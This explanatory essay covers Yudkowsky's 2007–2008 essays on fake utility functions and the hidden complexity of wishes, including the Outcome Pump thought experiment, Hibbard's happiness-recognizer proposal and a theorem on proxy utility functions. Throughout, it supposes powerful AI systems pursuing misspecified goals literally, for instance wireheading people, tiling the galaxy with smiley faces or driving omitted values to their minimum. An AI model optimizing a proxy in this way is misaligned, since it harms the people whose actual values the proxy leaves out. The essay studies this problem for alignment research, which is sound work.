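# Yudkowsky's essays on fake utility functions and the hidden complexity of wishes

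## What the five essays are and the ideas they rely on

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2007 and 2008 he published five short essays on the blog Overcoming Bias about what people value and why it is hard to give those values to a machine. He argued that human values do not reduce to one principle, that nobody can safely write them out as a wish, and that raising an AI kindly will not give it those values. The essays are an early statement of what AI safety researchers now call the complexity-of-value thesis, the claim that no short, directly written goal would lead a powerful AI to produce outcomes people would find good.

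### The essays in order

*Fake Selfishness* came first, on 8 November 2007. In it Yudkowsky recounts a conversation with a man who professed pure selfishness and wanted to convert him to it, and he uses the man's answers to show how people justify from a principle what they had already decided to do. *Fake Optimization Criteria* followed on 10 November. It offers natural selection as a practice case for spotting such rationalisation, because biologists know what natural selection selects for and can compare people's expectations with the results. (GreaterWrong (2007), a site that mirrors the posts, stamps this one at ten past midnight Universal Time, so in America it was still 9 November.)

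The best known of the five, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, appeared on 24 November 2007. It centers on the Outcome Pump, an imaginary mindless machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. In the main story, someone uses the machine to get their mother out of a burning building, and she comes out dead. *Fake Utility Functions*, published on 6 December 2007, criticizes people who believe they have found the one goal to program into a superintelligence. *Detached Lever Fallacy*, published on 31 July 2008, responds to the proposal to raise an AI the way loving parents raise a child.

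The four essays from 2007 belong to a single series of posts, most of which Yudkowsky had not planned. He had meant to publish *Fake Utility Functions* on 1 November, and about ten hours before it finally appeared, he posted *Fake Fake Utility Functions* to explain the delay. He had wanted an example of people misjudging what a simple criterion implies, and the strongest he knew came from the history of biology. That example needed an introduction to evolution, which grew into several posts. Further attempts to write the essay produced *Fake Selfishness* and *Fake Optimization Criteria*. Then he noticed that he had never explained why a simple utility function would not be enough, which took another string of posts. After that, he remembered how many people he had met who thought that an instruction to get someone's mother out of a fire already contains all the motives that shape a human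 rescue, so he wrote the Outcome Pump story as preparation for *Fake Utility Functions*.

Yudkowsky gives each of the main premises in *Fake Utility Functions* only a sentence or two, because his readers had just spent a month on the arguments for them. Someone who reads the essay on its own today will find many claims stated with little argument.

In 2015 MIRI collected the posts in a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which sorted them by theme and so separated the five essays. *Fake Selfishness*, *Fake Utility Functions* and *Detached Lever Fallacy* are in "Fake Preferences", a part of the volume *Mere Goodness*. The other two are in an earlier volume, *The Machine in the Ghost*. *Fake Optimization Criteria* is in the part "The Simple Math of Evolution", and *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is in "Fragile Purposes", a part about goal-directed systems in general.

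### Utility functions, criteria and complexity

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, so that an agent can prefer outcomes with higher numbers. Yudkowsky's own example, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (15 November 2007), is a man whose sister has pneumonia. The outcome in which she lives gets 1 and the outcome in which she dies gets 0. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, and without it 0.3. The agent scores each action by its expected utility, which is the utility of every outcome weighted by how probable the action makes it:

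EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so the agent gives it. Under this definition, the utility function can have as many terms as there are things the agent cares about, so it doesn't have to be short or track a single quantity.

The sister's life is a terminal value here, which means the brother wants it for its own sake. Penicillin has only instrumental value, because he wants it for what it leads to. If he believed it would kill her, he would fight to keep it from her. In this formalism, instrumental values do not appear in the utility function. They follow from beliefs about what causes what, and change when those beliefs change. A person who wants chocolate wants to get into the car to drive to the shop, but will not rip the door off with a steam shovel to do so. English uses "want" for both kinds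 of value, which makes them easy to confuse in argument. The distinction matters in what follows because anyone who claims that a single value explains all the others is claiming that all the others are instrumental.

An optimization criterion is whatever a process selects for, whether or not the process has a mind. Natural selection's criterion is inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves behind, including the copies its relatives pass on. Yudkowsky notes that natural selection is far too clumsy to *maximize* fitness, but he argues in *Fake Optimization Criteria* that it selects for nothing else, so mercy and politics don't affect the result.

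The last basic term, Kolmogorov complexity, comes from computer science. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky applies the idea to moral judgment. He argues that because a brain is finite, some finite description must cover every judgment its owner would make, but that description can still be enormous. In *Fake Utility Functions*, he compares hoping to find a simple utility function for human morality with hoping to compress a large computer file into 10 bits.

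### The "supergoal"

Yudkowsky thought he was partly to blame for the hunt for one ultimate goal. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out a design for what he called Friendly AI, meaning a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for people. He divided its goals into supergoals, which are desirable whatever they lead to, and subgoals, which are desirable only because they help bring about supergoals. In chess, the supergoal is winning, and a program values pieces only because having more of them tends to lead to a win. A subgoal inherits desirability in proportion to the probability that it will bring about the goal it serves, so an event with an 83% chance of bringing about a goal worth 14.81 inherits a worth of 12.29. "Supergoal" was his early word for a terminal value, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* entry.

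By "super" he had meant "parent", the place in a diagram where the arrows start. Some readers seem to have taken it to mean "supreme" and, by his account in *Fake Utility Functions*, went looking for the single rule from which all of ethics follows. He says only that the word may have contributed to this search, based on people he encountered. Others had attempted the same thing long before he used the word. Jeremy Bentham, for example, tried to reduce all value to pleasure in the eighteenth century. The 2001 document also did not suggest that people have a single supergoal. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that there is no clear level at which to locate human supergoals, and that the phrase "godawful mess" came to mind.

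### Where the many desires came from

*Thou Art Godshatter*, from 13 November 2007, explains why human values are so messy. Natural selection has one criterion, reproductive fitness. An engineer with the same criterion might build an animal that cared only about its own fitness and worked out how to act from that. It would eat because starving animals leave no offspring, and it would give up sweets once they harmed it. Yudkowsky grants that such a creature is possible in principle.

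Evolution never produced a brain that pursued reproductive fitness as an explicit goal, because for millions of years no brain could have done the reasoning. An animal cannot foresee that fat eaten in autumn will carry it through the winter to mate in spring, but it can learn which food tastes good. Selection therefore favoured brains that were rewarded by things that had tended to accompany reproduction in the past, such as sweet and fatty food, sex, status, helping siblings and finding things out. When human ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned for those same rewards. That was a much smaller change than rebuilding their motives around fitness, a concept nobody held explicitly until the twentieth century.

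Evolution selected only for fitness, but it produced a species that uses contraception, eats chocolate and listens to Bach. People have what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", and a desire for fitness itself is not one of them. The essays use this as a real case of a process with one simple criterion producing agents who do not share it, and as a reason to expect human values to be many and separate. A mother, for example, does not derive her love for her daughter from some more basic aim.

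It is less clear how much the premise proves. The figure of a thousand is rhetorical, and the argument concerns where desires came from, not how long a description of them would have to be. A few dozen inborn drives, elaborated by learning, would fit the same history.

### The complexity-of-value thesis

Later writing on AI alignment gathered these ideas into a thesis with three parts: intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility.

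Intrinsic complexity is the claim that human values consist of a large number of independent facts that no simple rule generates. The philosopher William Frankena listed things people seem to value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Even a single item on the list has many parts. Suppose someone asks an AI for worthwhile happiness. It proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After the user corrects it, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after another correction, a person living in a simulation. The user explains that the relationships have to be real, and now the AI needs a description of what makes a relationship good. Each correction adds information that the earlier ones did not contain.

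Incompressibility is the claim that human values cannot be derived from one simple principle. A companion claim is that no simple instruction will match those values by luck. In everyday life, values often seem to reduce to each other. Giving people a little more freedom tends to make them a little happier, so a weak happiness-maximizer might well promote freedom. A powerful maximizer would look for whatever produced the most happiness, and might settle on a vast number of brains held at maximum pleasure, with no freedom at all.

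There is also a counting argument for the complexity of human values. There are 2^8000 possible strings of 1,000 bytes, but fewer than 2^7921 programs of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one string in 2^79 can be shortened by even ten bytes. Most things of that size therefore have no short description. But this count applies to strings picked at random, and human values weren't picked that way. The physical world also looks complicated, yet its laws turned out to be compact. So the counting argument mostly shifts the burden of proof to those who think human values have a short description, and the rest of the case against them depends on the evolutionary account.

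Fragility is the claim that leaving a small piece out of a description of value can lose most of the value. An AI working from 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life might achieve none of the value, rather than 95% of it. The missing 50 bytes might require that somebody be conscious to enjoy that life. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky uses Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" as an example of a future that provides everything people want except control over their own lives. He wrote a separate essay on fragility, "Value is Fragile", in January 2009.

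The complexity-of-value thesis is different from the orthogonality thesis, though the two are easily confused. The orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal, but a good goal might still take scarcely more code than that one, and a careful programmer could then simply write it. The complexity-of-value thesis denies this. It also implies that value differs from factual reasoning, which does seem to have a compact core: prefer simpler hypotheses, and prefer those that fit the evidence. Factual reasoning seems to carry over to new problems, since human brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes went on to discover general relativity. If value has no such core, an AI that behaves well on a varied set of moral problems may still fail on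 a new one that differs from them.

All of this applies only to "non-meta" goals, which programmers write directly into the machine. It doesn't cover an AI that learns values from people, asks when an instruction is ambiguous, or works from a model of what its users mean. Yudkowsky had allowed for such designs early, in *Creating Friendly AI*, which separates the problem of getting particular decisions right from the problems of building an AI that can learn what is right and building one that wants to learn it. He considered endless lists of prohibitions irrelevant. In May 2024, during a dispute over what language models show, he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* insisting that its subject had always been the complexity of human values, not whether a superintelligence could understand them.

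The second restriction is that the thesis counts only methods a real developer could acceptably use. This is a little awkward for the mathematical wording. A fairly short program might in principle find human values by simulating evolution repeatedly until something like humanity appeared, so the Kolmogorov complexity of those values could be low on the strict definition. Defenders of the thesis rule such programs out because they would need absurd amounts of computing power and would create and discard billions of thinking species.

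With both restrictions, the thesis can look nearly obvious, because hardly anyone thinks we could write down today the goal that should govern the world permanently. Defenders of the thesis reply that the same problem also arises with small tasks, such as getting an AI to paint every car pink without it then filling the galaxy with pink cars.

### Who took the essays up

Yudkowsky restated the argument for an academic audience in a 2011 conference paper, "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures". *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* uses thought experiments from moral philosophy and evidence from psychology to reach the same conclusion, that human values are complex and difficult to specify. The web chapter *Value is Complex and Fragile* quotes the Outcome Pump essay at length and repeats its moral, but changes Yudkowsky's "an entire human morality" to "an entire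 human value system".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the problem to many more readers in *Superintelligence* (2014), which has a chapter on how to get human values into a machine. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, illustrated it with the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. The broom's utility function is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if not, with no term for a flooded workshop.

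Rational Animations adapted the Outcome Pump into a film, *The hidden complexity of wishes*, and released it on YouTube on 27 September 2023 as the first in a series on how hard it is to specify the right goal for an AI. Rational Animations changed the text slightly, with Yudkowsky's approval, mainly because the original refers to so many of his other posts.

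## Why one principle seems to explain every value

People who believe in one ultimate value usually have an answer when somebody names a value it seems to leave out. They might say that honesty benefits us in the long run, or that friendship matters because it makes us happy. In three of the essays, Yudkowsky argues that such answers are too easy to produce to count as evidence for the principle.

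### The egoist who wanted converts

The man in *Fake Selfishness* says that he is purely selfish and that Yudkowsky should be too. Yudkowsky asks why the man would want that, since a selfish person ought to prefer altruistic neighbours whom he can exploit. The man answers that a selfish Yudkowsky would see that he gains more from productive work than from, say, passing laws that infringe on other people's property. Yudkowsky replies that he already opposes such laws. He also considers himself an altruist, so he has taken a job that he expects to benefit many people, including the man, over one that pays more. It is hard to see what the man would gain by converting him, and a selfish person could surely find a more profitable use of the time.

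Then Yudkowsky asks whether the man started out wanting to be selfish and worked out that making converts was the most selfish thing he could do, or started out wanting to make converts and then looked for a selfish reason. The man admits that Yudkowsky may be right "about that last part".

Both routes end in the claim that converting people serves the man's interests, so we can't tell from the claim alone which one he took. The evidence is that he never compared making converts with anything else he might have done. Yudkowsky suggests further questions for people who call themselves selfish, about cases where selfishness has a clear and unwelcome implication. Would you rather stub your toe, or have a stranger tortured for fifty years without your ever knowing? Would you die now to save the Earth, or live in comfort for one more year and then die with it?

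This is one anecdote, and the opponent in it was unusually accommodating. A more stubborn egoist could say that he enjoys making converts, so the act is selfish. But if everything a person wants counts as self-interest, selfishness rules nothing out, and advising someone to be selfish has no content. A better objection is that a reason found late can still be a good one. Mathematicians often feel sure of a theorem before they can prove it, as a reader pointed out in the comments on another of Yudkowsky's posts. But other mathematicians can check the proof, while hardly anyone can check what pure selfishness implies about how to spend an afternoon.

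### Natural selection as a practice case

Sometimes the implications of a principle are easy to see. If the principle is that everyone should have a laptop, buying 5,000 cheap ones is better than spending the same money on a single gem-studded one for yourself. Yudkowsky's harder example in *Fake Optimization Criteria* is whether Robert Mugabe, then president of Zimbabwe, would resign if he cared only about the good of his country. It is reasonable to guess that he would, but this is hard to prove, because people can argue from almost any goal to almost any policy. Yudkowsky thinks we inherited this skill from ancestors who were good at persuading their tribe that its welfare required the death of a rival.

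Natural selection has a single known criterion, so Yudkowsky can use it to check such arguments against the facts. His example, told at more length in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), is a mistake that some serious biologists made before 1966. Vero Wynne-Edwards and others believed that predators hold back from breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. Selection among individuals would not produce such restraint, because the cubs of unrestrained foxes would eat the rabbits that a restrained fox left. So these biologists appealed to selection among groups, in which groups of restrained foxes survive while unrestrained groups starve.

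This is possible in principle, but the conditions are demanding. Yudkowsky gives the requirement as

C/B < F_ST

where C is what restraint costs the animal that practises it, B is the benefit to its neighbours, and F_ST measures how closely related neighbours are, on average. In one simulation he cites, altruism costs an animal 3% of its fitness, purely altruistic groups are twice as fit as purely selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the animals that die. Altruists and selfish animals then coexist. If the groups have 50 members instead, or the cost rises to 6%, the altruists disappear.

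According to Yudkowsky, the biologists started with an attractive picture of nature in balance and looked for a mechanism that might produce it, instead of starting with group selection and asking what it would produce. The egoist similarly looked for a selfish reason to make converts.

### What happened to Wade's beetles

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade set up strong group selection in the laboratory, using the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. In the experiment he published in 1976, each treatment had 48 populations, each started with 16 adults. Every 37 days, Wade counted the adults and founded a new set of populations. In one treatment he took the founders from the largest populations, and in another from the smallest. In a control treatment every population founded its own successor, which left only selection among individuals within each population.

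*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds of Wade's beetle experiment, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. The controls had fallen from more than 200 adults to about 50. Wade's result supports group selection as a real force, at least when an experimenter imposes it. Indiana University, where Wade is a professor, traces a recent review of research on selection at several levels back to this experiment.

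Yudkowsky is interested in how the small populations stayed small. He writes that the laboratory result was "Cannibalism," whereas Wynne-Edwards would have expected voluntary restraint and enough food for everyone. In the longer post, he writes that the adults came to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae".

In Wade's own measurements, adults in the populations selected for small size ate eggs and larvae at lower rates, on average, than adults in the controls. But these populations differed widely from one another, and the differences were statistically significant for five of the nine traits he measured. Some had more cannibalism than the controls, while others developed more slowly or had lower fertility. Wade concluded that there are many ways to achieve a low population size. Goldsby and colleagues also write that selecting for small groups raised cannibalism, which is true of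 some of Wade's populations but doesn't match his 1976 averages. The detail about female larvae does not appear in the 1976 paper.

This complicates the example, because lower fertility is fairly close to what Wynne-Edwards had in mind. A drop in fertility isn't voluntary restraint, and nothing suggests that these beetles were holding back so that others could eat. Still, some populations got small by having fewer young, which the one-word summary leaves out.

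The comparison has other weaknesses. Wynne-Edwards wanted to explain populations that avoid starvation, while Wade selected for small populations whether or not food was short. The beetles were also responding to more than one criterion, since selection among individuals continued inside every population and may have favoured cannibals by itself. The comparison still supports the more modest lesson that many different changes can satisfy a simple criterion, and that people who are fond of one of them tend not to list the others.

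### Complexity and a mother's love

*Fake Utility Functions* applies the same suspicion to goals for an AI. Yudkowsky describes people who propose that a superintelligence should maximize "complexity". When he asks what would happen to a mother's love for her children, they answer that the AI would notice how complicated parent-child relationships are and so encourage that love.

Yudkowsky first replies that a real complexity maximizer, having noticed that family relationships are complex, would look for something more complex. He doesn't say how to measure complexity, but under Kolmogorov complexity, random noise scores about as high as anything can. The maximizer would therefore do better to rearrange a family's atoms into a record of coin tosses than to leave the family alone. An advocate of the principle would surely object that he meant organized complexity, or the complexity of living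 things. He may have, but each qualification adds by hand something the principle was supposed to provide.

His second reply is that the advocate defends complexity by appealing to other values. The advocate says that complexity is a good goal because it would protect a mother's love, which suggests that the love is what he cares about. Someone who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love matters because it adds complexity, and that it would stop mattering if the relationship became simpler. Yudkowsky compares this to selling bananas, where you will sell more by arguing that bananas lead to better sex than by arguing that sex is only good when it leads to bananas.

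I don't think the second reply can carry as much weight as the first.

Evidence for a principle often comes from the things it explains. A physicist supports the law of gravity by showing that it predicts the orbits of the planets, and nobody concludes that the orbits are more fundamental than the law. A moral philosopher can likewise treat a mother's love as something a correct principle should get right. But the philosopher then has to deal with the cases the principle gets wrong, such as a universe full of noise, which are the cases raised in the first reply.

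### Hibbard's happy humans

Some of these proposals are more careful than "complexity". In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), published in a computer graphics journal, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison suggested first building fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their basic emotional values. Human happiness would reward the intelligent machines, and human unhappiness would punish them.

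In a May 2003 mailing list message, which Hibbard (2003) quotes in his answer, Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy this goal with "euphoride", an imaginary drug that makes people blissful, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins that display the right expressions. The design would seem to work while the AI was too weak to replace people with mannequins. In a draft book chapter three years later, Yudkowsky asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

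Hibbard (2006) replied that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build recognizers that are more accurate than people and that tiny pictures will not fool. He also complained that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with the neural networks in a story about an army project. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he added that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, and that Yudkowsky had mistaken it for a particular algorithm. On the drug, Hibbard cited psychology research that distinguishes pleasure from eudaimonic happiness, which is closer to living well.

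The reply about accuracy partly answers the smiley-face example. A recognizer that beats people at telling a human being from a drawing would probably reject the crudest fakes. But accuracy on the faces people ordinarily meet doesn't guarantee accuracy on objects that a superintelligence has designed to score well. Accuracy also doesn't help with the drug, because a drugged person's smile is real. The distinction between pleasure and living well does help with the drug, but it changes the goal. The goal now has to specify what living well consists of, which takes much longer to describe than what a smile looks like.

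### How far could values compress?

Hibbard's proposal is only one example, and someone could always come up with a better proposal. Yudkowsky ends *Fake Utility Functions* with a comparison to squeezing a large file into 10 bits, which applies to every such proposal. The general counting argument shows that few files can be compressed much.

There are 2^n strings of n bits. A program that saves at least k bits has a length of n − k bits or less, and there are 2^(n−k+1) − 1 such programs. Each program produces at most one string, so the share of strings that can be shortened by k bits or more is less than

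2^(n−k+1) / 2^n = 1 / 2^(k−1)

For a saving of ten bytes, k is 80, so the limit is one in 2^79 (about 6 × 10^23). The argument sometimes appears with a limit of 1 in 1,024 for ten bytes, but that number is for a saving of ten *bits*, counting only the programs that are exactly ten bits shorter. In Yudkowsky's comparison, there are only 2,047 possible programs of 10 bits or less, so almost nothing could have a description that short. But nobody is proposing a 10-bit morality. A page of text runs to more than 20,000 bits, and someone who believes values are simple would be happy with a description of that length.

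The larger problem with the counting argument is that human values are not a random string, and things that look random can still have a short description. The first billion digits of pi look random, but a short program prints them all. Before anyone knew of such a program, someone could have applied the counting argument to those digits just as well as to human values, and would have had reason to expect, wrongly, that no short program existed.

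The size of the human genome sets an upper limit on how much information people's inherited values can contain. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record. That comes to 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes, which must also hold the instructions for the rest of the body. The true figure for values must be much lower, since only part of the genome affects the brain and a lot of it is repetitive.

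The limit leaves out everything that people pick up from their parents, friends and culture. A genome also needs a cell and a womb to become a person, so it isn't quite a complete program. The limit does little to settle the dispute, because it easily has room for either a single page about pleasure or a thousand separate drives of a thousand bytes each, which would take up one megabyte.

### The case for simple values

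So far, the argument has been about what people want. The best defence of simple values accepts nearly all of that argument but denies that it settles what matters. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad. They can agree that people want knowledge, status, revenge and the love of their children, and that nobody derives these wants from a desire for pleasure, but they say people are often wrong about what is worth wanting. Yudkowsky leaves room for this reply. He calls the complexity of human morality a known fact "so far as descriptive theories of morality are concerned", and says the essay is only about why simple utility functions fail to compress our values.

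Hedonists can use Yudkowsky's evolutionary account to support their own view. If people care about status and revenge because those cravings once helped their ancestors to reproduce, the cravings look like poor evidence about what is good. The obvious objection is that natural selection produced pleasure too. Hedonists reply that we don't have to infer that pleasure is good from our urge to pursue it, because we can tell what it is like by feeling it. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether that reply works, and nothing in the three essays resolves the dispute.

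In a comment on *Fake Utility Functions*, one reader made a more practical version of the point. He recommended trying to compress your morality into as few explicit values as possible, then looking at where the short version goes wrong. He often found that he needed to change his original morality rather than the short version. Under Yudkowsky's approach, every mismatch counts as a failure of the short version. But people sometimes drop a moral conviction because it conflicts with a principle they find more compelling, and it would be strange if this were always a mistake.

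The other part of the defence is that a simple value can produce a complicated world. Natural selection has one criterion, and it produced orchids, whales and humans. Similarly, someone who cared only about happiness might build a world full of music, friendship and science, because people enjoy those things. So we can't reject hedonism just because the world we like is complicated.

This works well as long as the complicated things are the best way to get the pleasure. Natural selection produced whales because there was no shorter route to copying whale genes. A superintelligence might have a much shorter route to pleasure, such as vast numbers of brains that feel bliss and do nothing else. Hedonists could then say that such a future would be wonderful and that our horror at it is a prejudice, which is consistent, though few people will agree. Or they could say that such bliss is not the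 happiness they meant, as Hibbard did about the drug, but then they have to explain what else happiness requires.

Even a consistent hedonist doesn't quite refute the complexity-of-value thesis, because the thesis is about which outcomes people would find good. If most people would be appalled by a universe of blissful brains, the thesis holds for them, even if they are wrong to be appalled. The hedonist would also have to define pleasure for a machine. People understand the word because they have felt pleasure, but nobody knows how long the definition would be for a machine that hasn't.

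## The Outcome Pump and what a wish leaves out

Yudkowsky wrote the Outcome Pump story to show that even a modest request to a powerful machine, such as saving one person from a fire, depends on a great deal of moral philosophy. Someone who has given up on finding one principle behind all values might still hope to make such a request without working much of that philosophy out.

### The burning building

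In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an old woman is inside a burning building, and her child, who uses a wheelchair, can't go in after her. The child has an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't accept instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. So the child holds up a photo of the mother's head and shoulders, has the software extend the match to the rest of her body, and defines the goal by her distance from the centre of the building. The further away she gets, the lower the chance that time resets.

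The gas main under the building explodes. The mother's shattered body flies into the air, and its distance from the centre of the building increases quickly. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and every wish automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses it. The user starts to reach for the button, but a burning beam falls from the sky and crushes them.

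The obvious repair is to forbid explosions by making a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. Then the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky imagines a longer wish in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project, which drafted wishes like legal contracts. This wish defines the mother as the woman who gave birth to the user and shares half their genes. It also rules out getting her outside the building by crumbling the walls until the building has no boundaries, or by waiting until the fire is out for a worker to carry out her body.

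There is no obvious point at which to stop adding forbidden events to a wish. People reject a plan to blow up a building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would die, not because they have stored a rule against it. A list of forbidden events copies such judgments one at a time, which Yudkowsky compares to programming a chess machine by storing a move for every possible position.

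Asking for the mother to be alive would help, but the user also cares whether she is burned, whether the rescue traumatises her, and whether she ends up alone on a desert island. Saving her is worth the life of the family dog, but it is harder to say whether it is worth the life of a convicted murderer or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". We tend not to notice how much a wish leaves out because we never think of the terrible plans, just as the biologists who predicted restrained breeding never thought of cannibalism.

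Yudkowsky divides genies into three kinds. Some share all your criteria for judging outcomes, so you can safely tell them to do what you should wish for. Others are too weak or too stupid to be very dangerous. No wish is safe with the rest, which include the Outcome Pump. A commenter objected that this leaves out nearly safe genies, such as one that adopts the moral code of a randomly chosen living person. Whether such a genie would be good enough depends on how much harm a small difference in values does.

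### The pump as a formula

The essay describes the device precisely enough to write down what it does. If r(o) is the reset probability that the user assigns to outcome o, then

P_new(o) = P_old(o) × (1 − r(o)) / Z

where Z is the sum of P_old × (1 − r) over all outcomes, or the chance that a single run of time escapes a reset. Each run produces o with its ordinary probability and then survives with probability 1 − r(o). A reset starts another run with the same odds, so only the relative chances of survival matter in the end.

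In Yudkowsky's coin example, the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails. Heads gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.01 and tails gets 0.5 × 0.99, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

Yudkowsky's other example is a machine that spits out money. A $10 payout has a 99.999999% chance of a reset and a $100 payout has a 99.99999% chance. He presents this setting as a way to get as much money as possible, but it favors larger payouts fairly weakly. The chance of avoiding a reset is one in a hundred million for $10 and one in ten million for $100, so the larger payout is only ten times as likely to avoid one. If the machine ordinarily pays $10 a thousand times as often as $100, the user will still get $10 about 99% of the time.

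The same arithmetic applies to the fire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary rescue has a chance of 1 in 10 and a fatal explosion that throws the mother clear has a chance of 1 in a million. If the user enters only "she is outside", the pump resets every future in which she stays inside and never resets the other two outcomes. The rescue is then 100,000 times as likely as the explosion.

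Rewarding distance changes this only if the reward rises steeply with distance. Suppose rescuers would take her 50 metres from the centre of the building and the blast would throw her 100 metres. If the survival probability is proportional to distance, the explosion's relative odds double, but the rescue is still 50,000 times more likely. The blast would have to throw her 5,000 kilometres to be as likely as the rescue. But if the survival probability rises tenfold with every five metres, the extra 50 metres multiply the explosion's relative odds by ten billion, and it becomes 100,000 times more likely than the rescue.

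The fall from the window is a better example than the explosion because people do die jumping from burning buildings. If a fatal fall has a chance of 1 in 100, she dies about one time in eleven when the wish is only for her to be outside. A wish that doesn't mention her life can have this result even without a steep reward.

The formula also shows how much the Regret Button helps. Suppose that one such explosion in a thousand also kills the user before they can press the button. The button removes the other 999, making a fatal explosion a thousand times less likely. But in nearly all the explosions that remain, the user can't press the button, so the falling beam is not just bad luck. The button works only if the user presses it, and a user who is dead, unconscious or deceived won't.

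One reader proposed reversing the button, so that time resets unless a satisfied user types a long password. He admitted that the pump might then rewire the user's brain to hate their mother, but he thought this far less likely than a proper rescue.

### Improbable wishes

Another objection in the comments, which generalises this point, is that a wish is dangerous only if it asks for something improbable. Since no survival probability can exceed 1, the pump cannot make any outcome more than 1/Z times as likely as before. If the user enters only "she is outside" and she had about a 1 in 10 chance of getting out, that limit is about ten. The probability of the fatal explosion rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, a risk most people would accept for a near-certain escape.

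But if nobody is coming to help, the ordinary rescue might have a chance of only one in a billion, while the explosion's chance stays at one in a million. The plain wish then makes the explosion a thousand times as likely as the rescue, even with no reward for distance.

A design called a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, uses the same idea. A maximizer looks for the single action with the highest score. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the things a person might do in its place, and picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth. No action can then become more than ten times as likely as it was in the ordinary distribution. If people would almost never blow up a building to get somebody out, a quantilizer will almost never do so either. But it also misses the brilliant plans that no person would have thought of.

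A commenter who defended the story replied that the pump samples from physics, perhaps through small quantum differences between one run of time and the next, and not from what people expect. For a fire engine to arrive earlier would take a large coordinated change, while a gas explosion might take only a small one.

The answer was that small changes would be more likely to corrupt the pump's sensor, or make a firefighter set off earlier, because sensors and brains are also delicate. In any case, if a machine draws from a strange and inhuman distribution and produces strange results, the fault is in its sampling, not in the wish. The defender accepted roughly that reading but added that physics itself is a strange and inhuman distribution.

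If "1 in 10" means that rescuers reach one such fire in ten, then whether they will reach a particular fire may be nearly settled by the time the user presses Enter. If a crew is already on its way, the pump has little to do, but if no crew is coming, it has to search among very unlikely futures. Someone who uses an Outcome Pump is probably in the second situation. So the objection is right about the formula, but it is less reassuring for this user, whose chance of rescue without the pump is probably below 1 in 10.

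The rejoinder about sampling still matters outside the story because it implies that the danger of an incomplete wish depends on both the wish and how the machine searches for ways to fulfil it.

### When one value is missing

Yudkowsky argues that nobody can predict which of their values they will need to judge the path a genie takes. If so, an omission that looks harmless could ruin the result, which is the fragility claim.

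*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about a version of this problem. In its model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, and each attribute uses some of them. A robot is given a proxy utility function, a stand-in for what people want that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then increases the proxy's value for as long as it can.

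If this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a website that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the robot's proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement alone, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1. A site that started with 3, 3, 6 and 6 had a utility of 18, so it ends up worse off. The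 damage is limited, though, because the neglected attributes cannot fall below zero.

The main theorem gives a condition for unlimited damage. For every level of true utility, however low, the states that reach it within the resource limit must form a compact set (roughly, one that includes its own edges and does not run off to infinity in any direction). Optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute will then eventually push true utility below any given level, provided that the missing attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition, with each further unit of revenue worth less while the harm to well-being keeps growing.

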